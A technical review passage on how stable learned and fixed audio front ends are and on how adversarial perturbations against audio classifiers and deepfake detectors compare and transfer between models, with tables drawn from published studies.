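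The plain Fourier magnitude fails this test. Stretching a signal by 1% moves every frequency by 1%, which is 2 Hz for a harmonic at 200 Hz and 60 Hz for one at 6,000 Hz. In a 200 ms Hamming window, a steady tone takes up about 20 Hz of the spectrum, so the higher harmonic moves clear of its old position. The Fourier values there drop to almost zero, and those at its new position rise. Even a tiny stretch will do this to a high enough harmonic, so no single constant bounds the change for all signals. The problem is milder in the 25 ms frames of the MFCC recipe, where a tone takes up about 160 Hz.

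Stretching a signal shifts its higher frequencies further, and mel filters widen with frequency at about the same rate. ETSI's highest filter is centred near 7,160 Hz and is about 1,600 Hz wide. A 1% stretch moves a tone there by about 72 Hz, so most of its energy stays in the same band. Andén and Mallat show that the relative error is of the order of the stretch times Q, where Q is a filter's centre frequency divided by its width. Q is about 4.5 for this filter, so a 1% stretch gives an error of a few per cent. In a bank of 128 mel filters over the same range, each filter is about a fifth as wide, so the error bound is about five times larger.

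This result applies to the mel energies before the logarithm, and the logarithm can still magnify a small error in a quiet band. The result also doesn't automatically extend to learned filters, because SincNet and LEAF can learn narrow bands at high frequencies, where a slight change of speed would move a tone from one band to another.

Averaging over wide bands provides this stability but discards detail. Andén and Mallat's alternative, the scattering transform, recovers much of the detail with further layers of fixed wavelet filters. Each layer takes magnitudes without squaring them, partly to avoid amplifying unusually large values. No layer can enlarge a perturbation, because the filters have an upper frame bound of 1 and taking a magnitude never increases the distance between two numbers. The transform therefore has a small Lipschitz constant and is stable to time-warps without any training.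 It gave the best results of its day on a musical genre dataset and on phone classification in TIMIT.

### Filters that start at random

An unconstrained filter bank comes with no such guarantee. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023), in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio*, studied its state before training, when every weight is a random number. They took J filters of length T and scaled the weights so that the output energy equals the input energy on average over random draws. For a single draw, the output energy can be higher or lower, and its variance relative to the squared input energy is

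$$\frac{2}{J\,T^2}\sum_{\tau=-T}^{T}(T-|\tau|)\,\rho(\tau)^2$$

ρ(τ) is the signal's autocorrelation, meaning how closely the signal matches a copy of itself shifted by τ samples. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

A click matches itself only at a shift of zero, so the variance is 2/(JT). A steady tone matches itself at every whole cycle, so the sum is about T²/2 and the variance is about 1/J. With 40 filters of length 400, the typical deviation in output energy is about 1% for the click and 16% for the tone. Real sounds followed the same pattern in 1,000 random draws, with a snare drum varying least, speech more and a flute most. Voiced speech repeats with every cycle of the vocal folds, so vowels, like pitched notes, are unstable.

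These deviations are for one given sound. To find the range over all sounds, Haider and colleagues propose an approximation for the condition number:

$$\tilde\kappa = \frac{1 + 2\sqrt{\ln T / J}}{1 - 2\sqrt{\ln T / J}}$$

The formula holds for long filters and requires the number of filters, J, to exceed 4 ln T, where T is the filter length. For 40 filters of length 64, ln T is 4.16, the square root of (ln T)/J is 0.322, and the formula gives 1.645/0.355, or about 4.6. At length 1,024 it gives about 10.9. With 256 filters of length 64 it gives only 1.7, so many short filters are more stable than a few long ones.

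A condition number of 10.9 means that two perturbations of equal energy can differ in output amplitude by a factor of up to 3.3, which is small compared with the factor of almost 700 from the logarithm. Haider and colleagues call natural sounds "adversarial examples" to these layers, meaning that ordinary sounds trigger the instability. They did not attack a model.

Their theorems cover only random initial weights. They leave open whether training can compensate for the instability, though it did not in preliminary experiments. In *Hold Me Tight*, a trained layer of 256 free filters of length 32 had a condition number of 3.2, while the formula gives about 1.6 for the same layer before training. Training seems to have made this layer less stable, but the comparison is rough because 32 is short for the approximation.

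### SincNet and LEAF

Constrained learned filters fall between the fixed recipe and free filters, because training can change their frame bounds but a defender can work out the new bounds from a few hundred numbers. An ideal SincNet filter has a gain of 1 inside its band and 0 outside, so the squared gains at any frequency add up to the number of bands that cover it. Bands laid edge to edge would make the bank tight, while a gap between bands would make A zero. If training moved ten bands on top of one another, a perturbation there would grow in amplitude by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

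Real SincNet filters have soft edges, each 200 Hz wide, which changes the totals. When the bands are much narrower than that, each filter spreads over its neighbours and has a lower peak. For 40 Hz bands laid edge to edge, with weights taken directly from the formula, the squared gains add up to only about 0.25, compared with about 1 in the middle of a wide band. A layer that rescales its filters would need a new calculation.

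LEAF's Gabor filters have bell-shaped responses, each with a peak gain of 1 because the formula divides the filter by its width. The responses of 40 filters therefore add up to at most 40, even after training, so √B is at most about 6.3. Free filters have no such limit, because training can make their weights arbitrarily large. LEAF's limit doesn't cover the squaring and PCEN that follow the filters, and how much those steps amplify a change depends on the loudness of the input.

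The steps after the filters also matter in newer sinc designs. *SincDPNet* (2026), which recognises bathroom activities for assisted living, learns a cutoff and a bandwidth for each filter. It then takes magnitudes, applies batch normalisation, sets negative values to zero and keeps the largest value in each short stretch of time. Of these steps, only batch normalisation can enlarge a change substantially. It divides each channel by the spread of values seen in training and multiplies by a learned factor, so a channel that was usually quiet in training can get a large gain. That gain is fixed after training, so unlike the slope of a logarithm, it doesn't rise when a recording is quiet. A defender can read it from the trained model and include it in the bound.

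### Filter banks built to be stable

Designers can also train for stability. *Hold Me Tight* adds a small multiple of the condition number to the training loss, so the filters adapt to the task while staying nearly tight. It also tests a hybrid design, in which a learned 11-sample filter refines each channel of a fixed bank of mel-spaced filters. The task was to remove noise from speech. The table gives PESQ and the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR, in decibels) for the cleaned speech; higher is better for both.

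| Filter bank | κ | PESQ | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | 2 | 3.19 | 9.85 |
| Fixed mel-spaced filters | 1 | 3.23 | 9.58 |
| Free filters | 3.2 | 2.66 | 11.69 |
| Free filters with penalty | 1 | 2.77 | 11.99 |
| Hybrid | 1.2 | 3.38 | 8.86 |
| Hybrid with penalty | 1 | 3.39 | 8.68 |

The penalty made the free filters tight and slightly improved both scores. It made little difference to the hybrid, which was already nearly tight. Stability reduced quality very little, if at all, so the choice between free and hybrid filters depends on which measure of quality matters more.

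Hybrid banks can still be unstable at the start of training. In *Residual Hybrid Filterbanks*, Lostanlen, Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed band-pass filter makes its output more like a steady tone, which is the worst input for the randomly initialized learned filter that follows. They add a shortcut that carries the fixed filter's output around the learned filter. In a simulation with two filters, a strong enough shortcut reduced the fluctuations to those of an ordinary convolutional layer without making the two channels more alike.

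These calculations become harder when the layer skips samples, as most front ends do. A filter that moves 160 samples at a time produces 100 values a second, and at that rate, tones 100 Hz apart produce the same pattern of values, an effect called aliasing. Two such tones can reinforce or cancel each other if the filter lets both through, so adding up squared gains frequency by frequency no longer gives the exact bounds. *Hold Me Tight* ignores aliasing, assuming it is negligible for small steps.

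Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, include it. If G₀ is the sum of squared gains divided by the step size d, and G₁ to G_{d−1} measure the overlap between frequencies that aliasing confuses, then the following are valid frame bounds whenever A is positive:

$$A = \min_k \Big(G_0[k] - \sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Big), \qquad B = \max_k \Big(G_0[k] + \sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Big)$$

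The bank is tight only if G₀ is the same at every frequency and all the aliasing terms are zero. Haider and colleagues turned these conditions into two training penalties, which ran up to 32 times as fast as a standard one. In tests on single layers with random starting weights, both brought the condition number to within about one part in ten million of 1. Haider and colleagues have not yet tried the penalties in a large application. They also show that the size of the update limits how much one training step can worsen the bounds, but small losses could still add up over thousands of steps.

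In *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks*, Unser and Ducotterd (2024) avoid the need for a penalty by building each convolutional layer from a chain of simple modules that each preserve energy exactly. The layer therefore stays tight whatever values its parameters take during training. They also derive explicit Lipschitz constants for the other components of a convolutional network.

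A tight filter bank limits amplification in its own output, but not in later steps. *Hold Me Tight* next takes the logarithm of the squared magnitudes, which can amplify a faint perturbation in a quiet channel as much as a log-mel front end would.

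## Which front end has been easier to fool in direct comparisons?

The few direct comparisons conflict on which front end is easier to fool, and most changed the back end along with the front end. In the best-controlled one, a network that took raw audio withstood louder perturbations than a nearly identical network that took log-mel features. In another, SincNet, which also takes raw audio, was the easiest of five networks to fool. In a benchmark of twelve deepfake detectors, which front end was easier to fool depended on the attack, and some of the benchmark's figures cannot be right.

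### The same network on log-mel features and raw audio

Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked five networks that sort everyday sounds into 41 classes. Two were DenseNets, in which each block of layers passes on its input along with its output. One DenseNet took log-mel features and the other took the waveform, both from audio at 32,000 samples a second. The other three networks had different designs and took log-mel features with 64 bands.

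The attacks covered 246 clips, six from each class, and used full knowledge of each network. The two main attacks look for the smallest change to the waveform that produces any wrong answer. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current sound, steps to the closest point where the answer should change, and repeats until the answer changes. The other attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed for images, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for answers that are still correct. Both succeeded on at least 97.9% of clips for every network, so the networks have to be compared by SNR rather than success rate.

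| Network | Input | Accuracy on unaltered clips | SNR, DeepFool | SNR, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Log-mel | 80.9% | 52.5 dB | 52.1 dB |
| CRNN | Log-mel | 84.4% | 49.4 dB | 50.6 dB |
| GCNN | Log-mel | 84.4% | 51.0 dB | 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet | Log-mel | 89.9% | 55.4 dB | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet | Waveform | 86.1% | 41.8 dB | 45.6 dB |

Of the five networks, the raw-audio DenseNet took the loudest perturbations to fool and the log-mel DenseNet the quietest. If the SNRs follow the standard formula, the perturbations for the raw-audio DenseNet had 4.8 times the amplitude of those for the log-mel DenseNet under DeepFool, and 3.2 times under the Carlini and Wagner attack. For a 16-bit recording with an average amplitude of 3,000, DeepFool's perturbations would average about 24 for the raw-audio network and 5 for the log-mel one. Both are very quiet, so neither network was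 safe. Subramanian and colleagues conclude only that raw-audio models "might be more robust".

The logarithm could explain the gap, since it lets a faint sound in a quiet band change the features a lot. In one of their examples, a glockenspiel recording, the Carlini and Wagner attack put noise into the silence at the end, which fits this explanation. DeepFool added little there and spread its noise across the spectrum. But this single recording doesn't show that attacks on log-mel networks produce more noise in silences than attacks on raw-waveform networks do. It does illustrate why SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear.

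There are other possible explanations for the gap. The comparison used one trained network of each kind, and a second training run might have given a different result. The raw network was also almost four points less accurate. An attack can also produce a louder perturbation because it searches badly. The DenseNets average the probabilities from eight output layers, so Subramanian and colleagues had to attack those averages instead of the unscaled scores that such attacks normally use. A probability close to 100% hardly changes when the input changes slightly, which leaves the attack with a weak gradient. The two DenseNets were about equally confident, at 95% and 94% on average, so this doesn't obviously favour either, but a stronger attack might still narrow the gap.

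The paper's summary gives DeepFool's SNR across all five networks as 41.81 dB, which looks like a copying error. That is the value for the raw DenseNet, and the average of the five is 50.0 dB. Even if the raw DenseNet's value is the wrong one, the 10 dB gap under the other attack remains.

### Transfer between those networks

Subramanian and colleagues also tested each network's perturbed clips on the other four. The table gives the percentage that fooled each network, counting DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack together.

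| Network attacked | Made for VGG13 | Made for CRNN | Made for GCNN | Made for log-mel DenseNet | Made for raw DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | | 5.69 | 9.96 | 1.02 | 3.05 |
| CRNN | 5.89 | | 6.71 | 0.81 | 2.03 |
| GCNN | 6.30 | 4.88 | | 1.63 | 2.85 |
| Log-mel DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | | 0.61 |
| Raw DenseNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | |

Two attacks on 246 clips produce 492 perturbed clips per network, so 0.20% is a single clip. Of the 1,968 perturbed clips made for the log-mel networks, only that one fooled the raw-audio DenseNet, and it was made for the log-mel DenseNet. Subramanian and colleagues infer that a shared input and a shared architecture both help perturbations transfer. Perturbations did transfer most often among the three networks with identical 64-band features.

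Differences in loudness complicate this reading. Perturbations made for the log-mel networks had SNRs of about 49 to 56 dB, while those made for the raw DenseNet had to be louder, at 42 to 46 dB. The log-mel perturbations were unlikely to fool the raw DenseNet, since even perturbations designed for it needed to be louder than that. The raw DenseNet's perturbations were the loudest of all, which gave them a better chance against the log-mel networks. A fair test would first scale every perturbation to the same loudness.

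### Universal perturbations for five waveform classifiers

SincNet did badly in the other early comparison. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, which are fixed sounds that fool a network when added to almost any clip. Their five networks all took the waveform as input and sorted recordings of up to about three seconds into ten types of city sound, such as drilling, sirens and dog barks. They built each perturbation from 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others.

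Two methods produced the perturbations. The iterative method goes through the clips one at a time. When the current perturbation fails on a clip, the method adds the smallest change that works, then keeps the total perturbation within a maximum size. The penalty method optimises one perturbation over batches of 100 clips, balancing its loudness against the number of clips that are still classified correctly. This table gives success rates and signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) for untargeted attacks.

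| Network | First layer | Iterative method | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 16 free filters | 41.2% at 25.2 dB | 87.6% at 20.4 dB |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 64 frozen gammatone filters | 73.7% at 22.9 dB | 85.8% at 20.6 dB |
| ENVnet-V2 | 32 free filters | 66.9% at 25.0 dB | 83.1% at 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 80 sinc filters | 88.6% at 24.0 dB | 91.9% at 30.0 dB |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 227 sinc filters | 83.8% at 26.4 dB | 86.5% at 23.6 dB |

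(Gammatone filters are band-pass filters modelled on the inner ear.)

SincNet gave the most wrong answers under both methods. Under the penalty method, the perturbation that fooled it was also the quietest, by more than 6 dB. When Abdoli and colleagues tried to force a chosen answer instead, they succeeded against SincNet 97.1% of the time at 30.4 dB, averaged over the ten possible targets. The iterative method's results are less clear, because SincNet's perturbation was louder by SNR than those for three of the other networks.

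The last row is the main reason to think that learned sinc filters alone did not determine how easily a network was fooled. SincNet+VGG19 starts with the same kind of layer as plain SincNet but feeds the output into VGG19, a much deeper network designed for images. Under the penalty method, its results were closer to those of the gammatone network than to those of plain SincNet. It also had more filters than plain SincNet, so the back end wasn't the only difference between the two.

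1D CNN Rand and 1D CNN Gamma, both tested by Abdoli and colleagues, come closest to isolating the front end because they have the same layers after the first. Rand's first-layer filters are learned in training, while Gamma's are frozen, longer and more numerous. Under the iterative method, 41.2% of attacks succeeded against Rand and 73.7% against Gamma, which on its own would have been good evidence for learned filters. But under the stronger penalty method, the two networks were almost equal in both success rate and SNR.

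Perturbations also transferred unevenly between networks. With the iterative method, the perturbation made for the gammatone network fooled SincNet on 62.7% of clips, while the one made for SincNet fooled the gammatone network on 20.7%. Their SNRs were about 1 dB apart, so loudness doesn't explain much of the difference. SincNet seems to have been sensitive to perturbations in general, including those made for other networks. Testing it with random noise at the same SNR would show whether it was fragile to noise of any kind.

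None of the five networks used MFCCs or log-mel features, so the study does not show whether SincNet is easier to fool than either. The perturbations were fairly loud, and people in listening tests heard the added noise but still recognised the original sounds. The perturbations also worked poorly when played through the air.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to generate universal perturbations against the published SincNet speaker model. The network turns random numbers into a 200 ms perturbation, which they repeated to cover the whole recording. On TIMIT, this raised the share of misidentified sentences from 1.52% to 97.0% at a reported signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 49.9 dB. On LibriSpeech, which has five times as many speakers, the share rose from 0.30% to 96.3% at 31.2 dB. Attacks meant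 to make SincNet name a chosen speaker succeeded 97.2% of the time on TIMIT and 64.1% on LibriSpeech, averaged over five target speakers.

Li and colleagues attacked only SincNet, so their results show that it is vulnerable but not whether it is more vulnerable than other models. In their tests, with the same network design, attack and SNR formula, the perturbation had to be 18.7 dB louder on LibriSpeech than on TIMIT. A comparison of front ends therefore has to use the same recordings as well as the same back end.

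### MFCCs, spectrograms and wavelets

In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) kept the back end fixed. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on environmental sounds represented as MFCCs, STFT spectrograms or wavelet transforms, and ran six attacks on each version. The wavelet version was the most accurate and took more effort to attack than either of the others.

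This is useful evidence about MFCCs, which neither earlier comparison tested. But all three front ends are hand-engineered, so the comparison can't show whether training the filters would have helped.

Comparisons like this also depend on where the attacker makes the change. If an attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1, log energies permit about a 10% change in a band's energy, whether the band is loud or almost silent. For raw spectral magnitudes, the same limit could permit a large relative change in a quiet band and almost none in a loud one. For MFCCs, the permitted change depends on how the software scales the cosine transform. The same limit on the features can therefore allow different changes to the sound, so a fair comparison of front ends has to make and measure the changes in the waveform.

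### Twelve deepfake detectors

The largest comparison is a benchmark of synthetic speech detectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and colleagues (2025) attacked six that take raw audio and six that take spectrograms. They trained all twelve on three datasets and tested them on those and two others.

Their main measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the detector almost always gives the genuine recording the more suspicious score.

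On unaltered recordings, the raw detectors averaged 0.75 and the spectrogram detectors 0.86. Nearly all of the gap came from two of the five datasets. The averages were 0.65 and 0.94 on WaveFake, which none of the detectors had trained on, and 0.78 and 0.96 on CodecFake. On the three ASVspoof datasets, the two groups were within 0.04 of each other.

A summary of the paper lists its raw detectors as RawNet3, MS-ResNet, SeNet, LCNN, Res-TSSDNet and Inc-TSSDNet. Only RawNet3 is known to use filters like SincNet's. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (2022), which introduced RawNet3, describes a first layer that extends the sinc layer to complex-valued filters, followed by a logarithm and mean normalisation, two steps borrowed from hand-engineered front ends. RawNet3 was built for speaker verification, and Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks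 on Audio DeepFake Detection*, adapted it to detect fakes before attacking it and two other detectors. The two TSSDNets apply ordinary convolutional layers to the waveform. MS-ResNet, SeNet and LCNN are general network designs, and their names don't indicate any particular front end.

Uddin and colleagues applied eight kinds of alteration. Four are ordinary audio processing that doesn't use the detector: shifting the pitch, smoothing with a median filter, adding Gaussian noise and storing samples less precisely. The other four are gradient-based attacks: the single-step gradient sign method, DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back within a size limit after each one. The table gives AUC averaged over the five datasets.

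| Alteration | Six raw detectors | RawNet3 alone | Six spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Less precise samples | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Single-step gradient sign | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
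| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The raw detectors did better than the spectrogram detectors in six of the eight rows with an alteration, although they started from a lower AUC. The two groups tied under the single-step attack. Under PGD, the raw detectors did far worse, ranking a fake as more genuine than a real recording about nine times out of ten. Which kind of input looks easier to fool in this table therefore depends on the attack.

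RawNet3's results are hard to reconcile with the earlier results for SincNet. Both networks use sinc-type filters, but SincNet was the most fragile in the earlier comparison, whereas RawNet3 was among the least fragile in its own, with the highest AUC of the six raw detectors under PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. RawNet3's logarithm and mean normalisation may have helped, or its back end may have.

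### Problems with the benchmark's figures

AUC may make DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look weaker than they were, because both stop soon after the detector's answer changes. Suppose a detector flags anything with a score above 0.5, and genuine recordings score about 0.1. If the attacker lowers every fake from 0.9 to 0.49, the detector misses all of them. But every fake still scores higher than every genuine recording, so the AUC stays at 1. PGD keeps altering the recording after the answer changes, which would explain why it lowered the raw detectors' AUC so much further. This explanation assumes that Uddin and colleagues altered only the fakes, as an attacker trying to evade detection would.

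The results for spectrogram detectors have more serious problems. On ASVspoof 5, the newest dataset, each of the six spectrogram detectors has exactly the same AUC and equal error rate under all four gradient-based attacks. Four different algorithms are very unlikely to produce results that match to two decimal places on every detector. For CQTNet, the AUC for every dataset and gradient-based attack equals the average AUC of the other five, so its row appears to contain averages instead of its own results.

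Some pairs of figures contradict each other. If a detector has an equal error rate of e, there is a threshold at which it catches a share 1 − e of the fakes and clears a share 1 − e of the genuine recordings. Every caught fake scores above every cleared recording. This alone puts at least (1 − e)² of all pairs in the right order, so

$$\text{AUC} \ge (1-e)^2$$

For two spectrogram detectors on median-filtered recordings from ASVspoof 2019, the paper reports an AUC of 0.60 and an equal error rate of 0.20. These figures are inconsistent, because an equal error rate of 0.20 requires an AUC of at least 0.64. Averaging over several filter strengths can't explain the mismatch. The minimum AUC for an equal error rate e is (1 − e)², and the average of (1 − e)² is never smaller than the square of the average of 1 − e.

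The paper's text also doesn't match its tables in places. Uddin and colleagues write that the detectors generalise well to the two datasets they were not trained on, but on ASVspoof 5, one of the two, the average AUCs were 0.58 and 0.62, not far above guessing. They also describe RawNet3 and Res-TSSDNet as more robust to the gradient-based attacks. Res-TSSDNet did have the highest AUC of the raw group under the single-step attack, but its AUC under PGD was 0.05.

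It is also unclear how loud the attacks were. Uddin and colleagues list ε values from 0.001 to 0.2 for the single-step attack. If samples run from −1 to 1, speech with an average amplitude of 3,000 in 16-bit units would have an SNR of 39 dB at the lowest ε and about −7 dB at the highest, where the perturbation is louder than the speech. The main tables give one result per attack rather than one for each strength, so they don't show how much damage the quiet versions did.

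The spectrogram results would be suspicious even without these errors. PGD can take the same step as the single-step attack and then improve on it, yet it lowered the spectrogram detectors' AUC by only 0.01 more than the single-step attack did. Athalye and colleagues regard this kind of result as a sign that gradients are not guiding the attack properly. PGD behaved as expected on the raw detectors, where the extra steps lowered the AUC from 0.35 to 0.09.

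Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the best detectors on attacked recordings. The two that use raw audio, RawNet3 and Res-TSSDNet, reached average AUCs of 0.80 and 0.71. The two that use spectrograms, FFD and CORE, reached 0.85 and 0.82. Each of the four remained 0.03 to 0.07 below its own AUC on unaltered recordings. The raw-audio pair's average of 0.76 is slightly higher than the original raw-audio average of 0.75 only because the original average includes the four weaker raw-audio detectors.

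After retraining, the spectrogram pair kept a lead of about 0.08, close to their lead in ordinary accuracy before any attack, so adversarial training didn't clearly help one type of input more than the other. The paper doesn't describe computing new perturbations against the retrained detectors, as a real attacker would.

### Why SNRs from different papers cannot be ranked

The SNRs from these studies can't show which front end needed the loudest perturbation. A universal perturbation has to work on hundreds of clips, so it is normally louder than one made for a single clip, whatever the front end. That difference in task mostly explains the gap between the 20 to 30 dB in Abdoli and colleagues' results and the 42 to 56 dB in Subramanian and colleagues'. The datasets and success rates also differ.

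The papers also calculate SNR differently, or at least print different formulas. Li and colleagues print

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

where x′ is the altered recording. This lacks the squares of the standard formula, so it gives half the standard value. If they used it as printed, their 49.9 dB on TIMIT is 99.7 dB by the usual definition. The perturbation would then average 0.03 units in a 16-bit recording with an average amplitude of 3,000, too small for the format to store. Yet they describe the noise as noticeable, so the printed formula is probably not the one they used. In their work on single recordings, the printed formula has an extra square and doubles the standard value. If they used that one here too, 49.9 dB becomes 24.9 dB and the perturbation averages 170 units. One reported number can therefore mean anything from a plainly audible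 hiss to nothing at all.

Abdoli and colleagues give a correct formula for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), but they keep their samples between 0 and 1, which presumably puts silence near 0.5. If they calculated the SNR on those values, they counted the constant 0.5 as part of the signal's energy. For a clip that varies around 0.5 with an average amplitude of 0.1, this would raise the SNR by about 14 dB. The SNRs for their five networks would still be comparable with each other, because the same clips and offset apply to each, but not with those in another paper.

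Subramanian and colleagues don't give a formula for SNR, and their tables may use different scales. Their untargeted Carlini and Wagner attacks had SNRs of about 46 to 56 dB. For targeted attacks between pairs of musical instruments, they report 93 to 109 dB, averaged over all five networks. With a good search, forcing a particular wrong answer can't take a smaller perturbation than getting the easiest wrong answer, so the targeted SNRs shouldn't be higher. They are roughly double the untargeted ones, which again looks like a missing or extra square.

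### Robustness to noise

Many developers test their front ends with background noise. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, for instance, tested LEAF with Gaussian noise added to the recordings. These tests don't measure resistance to attacks, because random noise pushes the features in no particular direction, while an attacker looks for the direction that does the most damage.

The size of the difference follows from a simple approximation. Close to a given recording, the loss changes by the sum of each sample's gradient times its perturbation. If the gradient has size G and the perturbation has size r, an attacker who lines them up changes the loss by rG. Random noise of the same size changes it by a typical amount of only

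$$\frac{rG}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of samples. For one second at 16,000 samples a second, √n is about 126. Random noise has to be 126 times larger, or 42 dB louder, to move the loss as far.

A defender who tested Subramanian and colleagues' networks only with white noise would have judged them fairly robust. White noise at 20 dB SNR fooled the networks on 21% of clips, and the single-step gradient attack at the same SNR fooled them on 31%. The Carlini and Wagner attack fooled them on 99.5%, with perturbations more than 25 dB quieter.

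A front end can also become more robust to noise without becoming more robust to attack. White noise spreads its energy evenly, so a band 160 Hz wide receives about 2% of the noise between 0 and 8,000 Hz. If training has stacked several filters on that band, the extra sensitivity there will barely affect the result of a noise test. An attacker can put all of the perturbation's energy into the band, which gives it 50 times as much as white noise of the same total energy would. PCEN has a similar gap, because it handles steady Gaussian noise best.

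Noise results are still useful as a control. If one network gives many more wrong answers than another under random noise at the same SNR, part of its weakness under attack may not depend on the attacker's skill. Li and colleagues ran this control and found that their 200 ms universal perturbations did more damage than random noise of equal SNR. At SNRs above 52 dB, their 600 ms perturbations could do less damage than random noise, which the researchers attributed to too little training.

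### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparisons so far have usually set a log-mel front end against a waveform network with no logarithm, so any difference could come from learning the filters or from dropping the logarithm. An experiment to settle the question would vary the filters and the compression separately. It could test fixed mel filters, mel filters adjusted in training, sinc filters, and free filters that start from the mel scale, each with a logarithm, PCEN or no compression. With 80 channels and one output every 10 ms, all twelve combinations would fit the same back end. MFCCs would need a small extra layer to expand their 13 coefficients.

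Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues have already done part of this work by training networks with different combinations of filters and compression to compare their accuracy. Attacking networks like those would answer a good part of the question with little extra effort.

Each combination would need several training runs from different random starts. With 246 clips, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points from the choice of clips alone, and retraining adds more. The experimenters could attack only clips that every network classifies correctly, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't distort the result, and compare the perturbations clip by clip.

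The experimenters would attack the waveform, passing gradients through the entire front end, and save the results as 16-bit audio before testing them. They would check some gradients by nudging samples and measuring the change in loss. They would run each attack from several starting points and add steps until the perturbations stopped getting quieter. They would also try every perturbation on every other network at equal loudness. If a perturbation made for a different front end fools a network at a higher SNR than the best one made for that network, the direct attack has failed to find the smallest perturbation, and the network is less robust than it appeared.

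A comparison should plot attack success rate against SNR, using one stated formula for SNR, and show the curve for random noise alongside. It also needs a listening test, because a front end may lead attackers to put noise into silence, where listeners may notice it even when the SNR is high. The tests would then have to be repeated after adversarial training, with settings tuned separately for each front end and new perturbations computed against the retrained networks.

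If adding logarithmic compression to raw-audio networks removed their advantage, compression would be the likely cause of the gap between the two DenseNets. If sinc filters were still easier to fool than free filters with the same compression and back end, the restriction to band-pass shapes would be the more likely cause of SincNet's poor results.

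## Do attacks made for one front end work against another?

Attacks made for one front end sometimes work against another, and success rates in published tests range from 0% to 100%. The two systems usually differed in other ways too, so most of these rates don't isolate the effect of the front end.

Transfer matters most to an attacker who can't see the target's weights. The attacker downloads or trains a similar model, called a surrogate, computes a perturbation using full access to it, and plays the result to the real system. The target receives no queries before the attack, so its operator has no suspicious activity to notice. This is a standard way to attack image classifiers, but it has worked less often in audio. Abdullah and colleagues noted in their 2020 survey that most attack papers didn't test for transfer, and that those that did had largely failed to achieve it.

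### Why a perturbation might transfer

Suppose the attacker lines up a perturbation of size r with the surrogate's gradient, and that the target's gradient has size G and lies at an angle θ to the surrogate's. For small perturbations, the target's loss changes by about

$$r\,G\cos\theta$$

To a first approximation, a transferred perturbation must be 1/cos θ times as large as one made directly for the target to have the same effect, where θ is the angle between the two. If cos θ is 0.1, the transferred perturbation must be 20 dB louder. For two unrelated directions in a one-second waveform of 16,000 samples, cos θ is typically about 1/√16,000, or 0.008, and the transferred perturbation works no better than random noise.

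Sharing a front end should raise cos θ. If both models use the same MFCCs, both gradients pass back through the same calculation, so they lie in the same 1,274-dimensional space of directions that can affect the coefficients. Two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of 1/√1,274, or 0.028, which is 3.5 times the value without that restriction. The real value is probably higher, because the logarithm weights both gradients towards the same quiet bands. Similar training can also align the back ends. The attacker's goal matters too. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) links transfer to untargeted attacks.

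The angle is the same in both directions, so it can't explain cases where attacks on model A work against model B but not the reverse. Those cases must have another cause, such as one model needing a much smaller perturbation than the other.

### Deepfake detectors with four kinds of input

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the most complete test across front ends in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*. They trained detectors on MFCCs, on linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs, which are like MFCCs but with evenly spaced filters), on log spectrograms and on the waveform. All were about 99% accurate or better. They then altered fake recordings, in 40 small gradient steps, until a detector accepted them as genuine. The table gives the percentage of altered recordings that fooled each detector.

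| Attack made for | LFCC detector | MFCC detector | Spectrogram detector | Waveform detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC detector | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| MFCC detector | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Spectrogram detector | 96 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Waveform detector | 64 | 39 | 99 | 100 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that using the waveform is a good defence against attacks made on features, but their detectors also differed in their back ends. The three feature detectors were ResNets, which were designed for images, and the waveform detector was a RawNet. If it was the anti-spoofing version of RawNet2, even its filters may have been fixed rather than learned.

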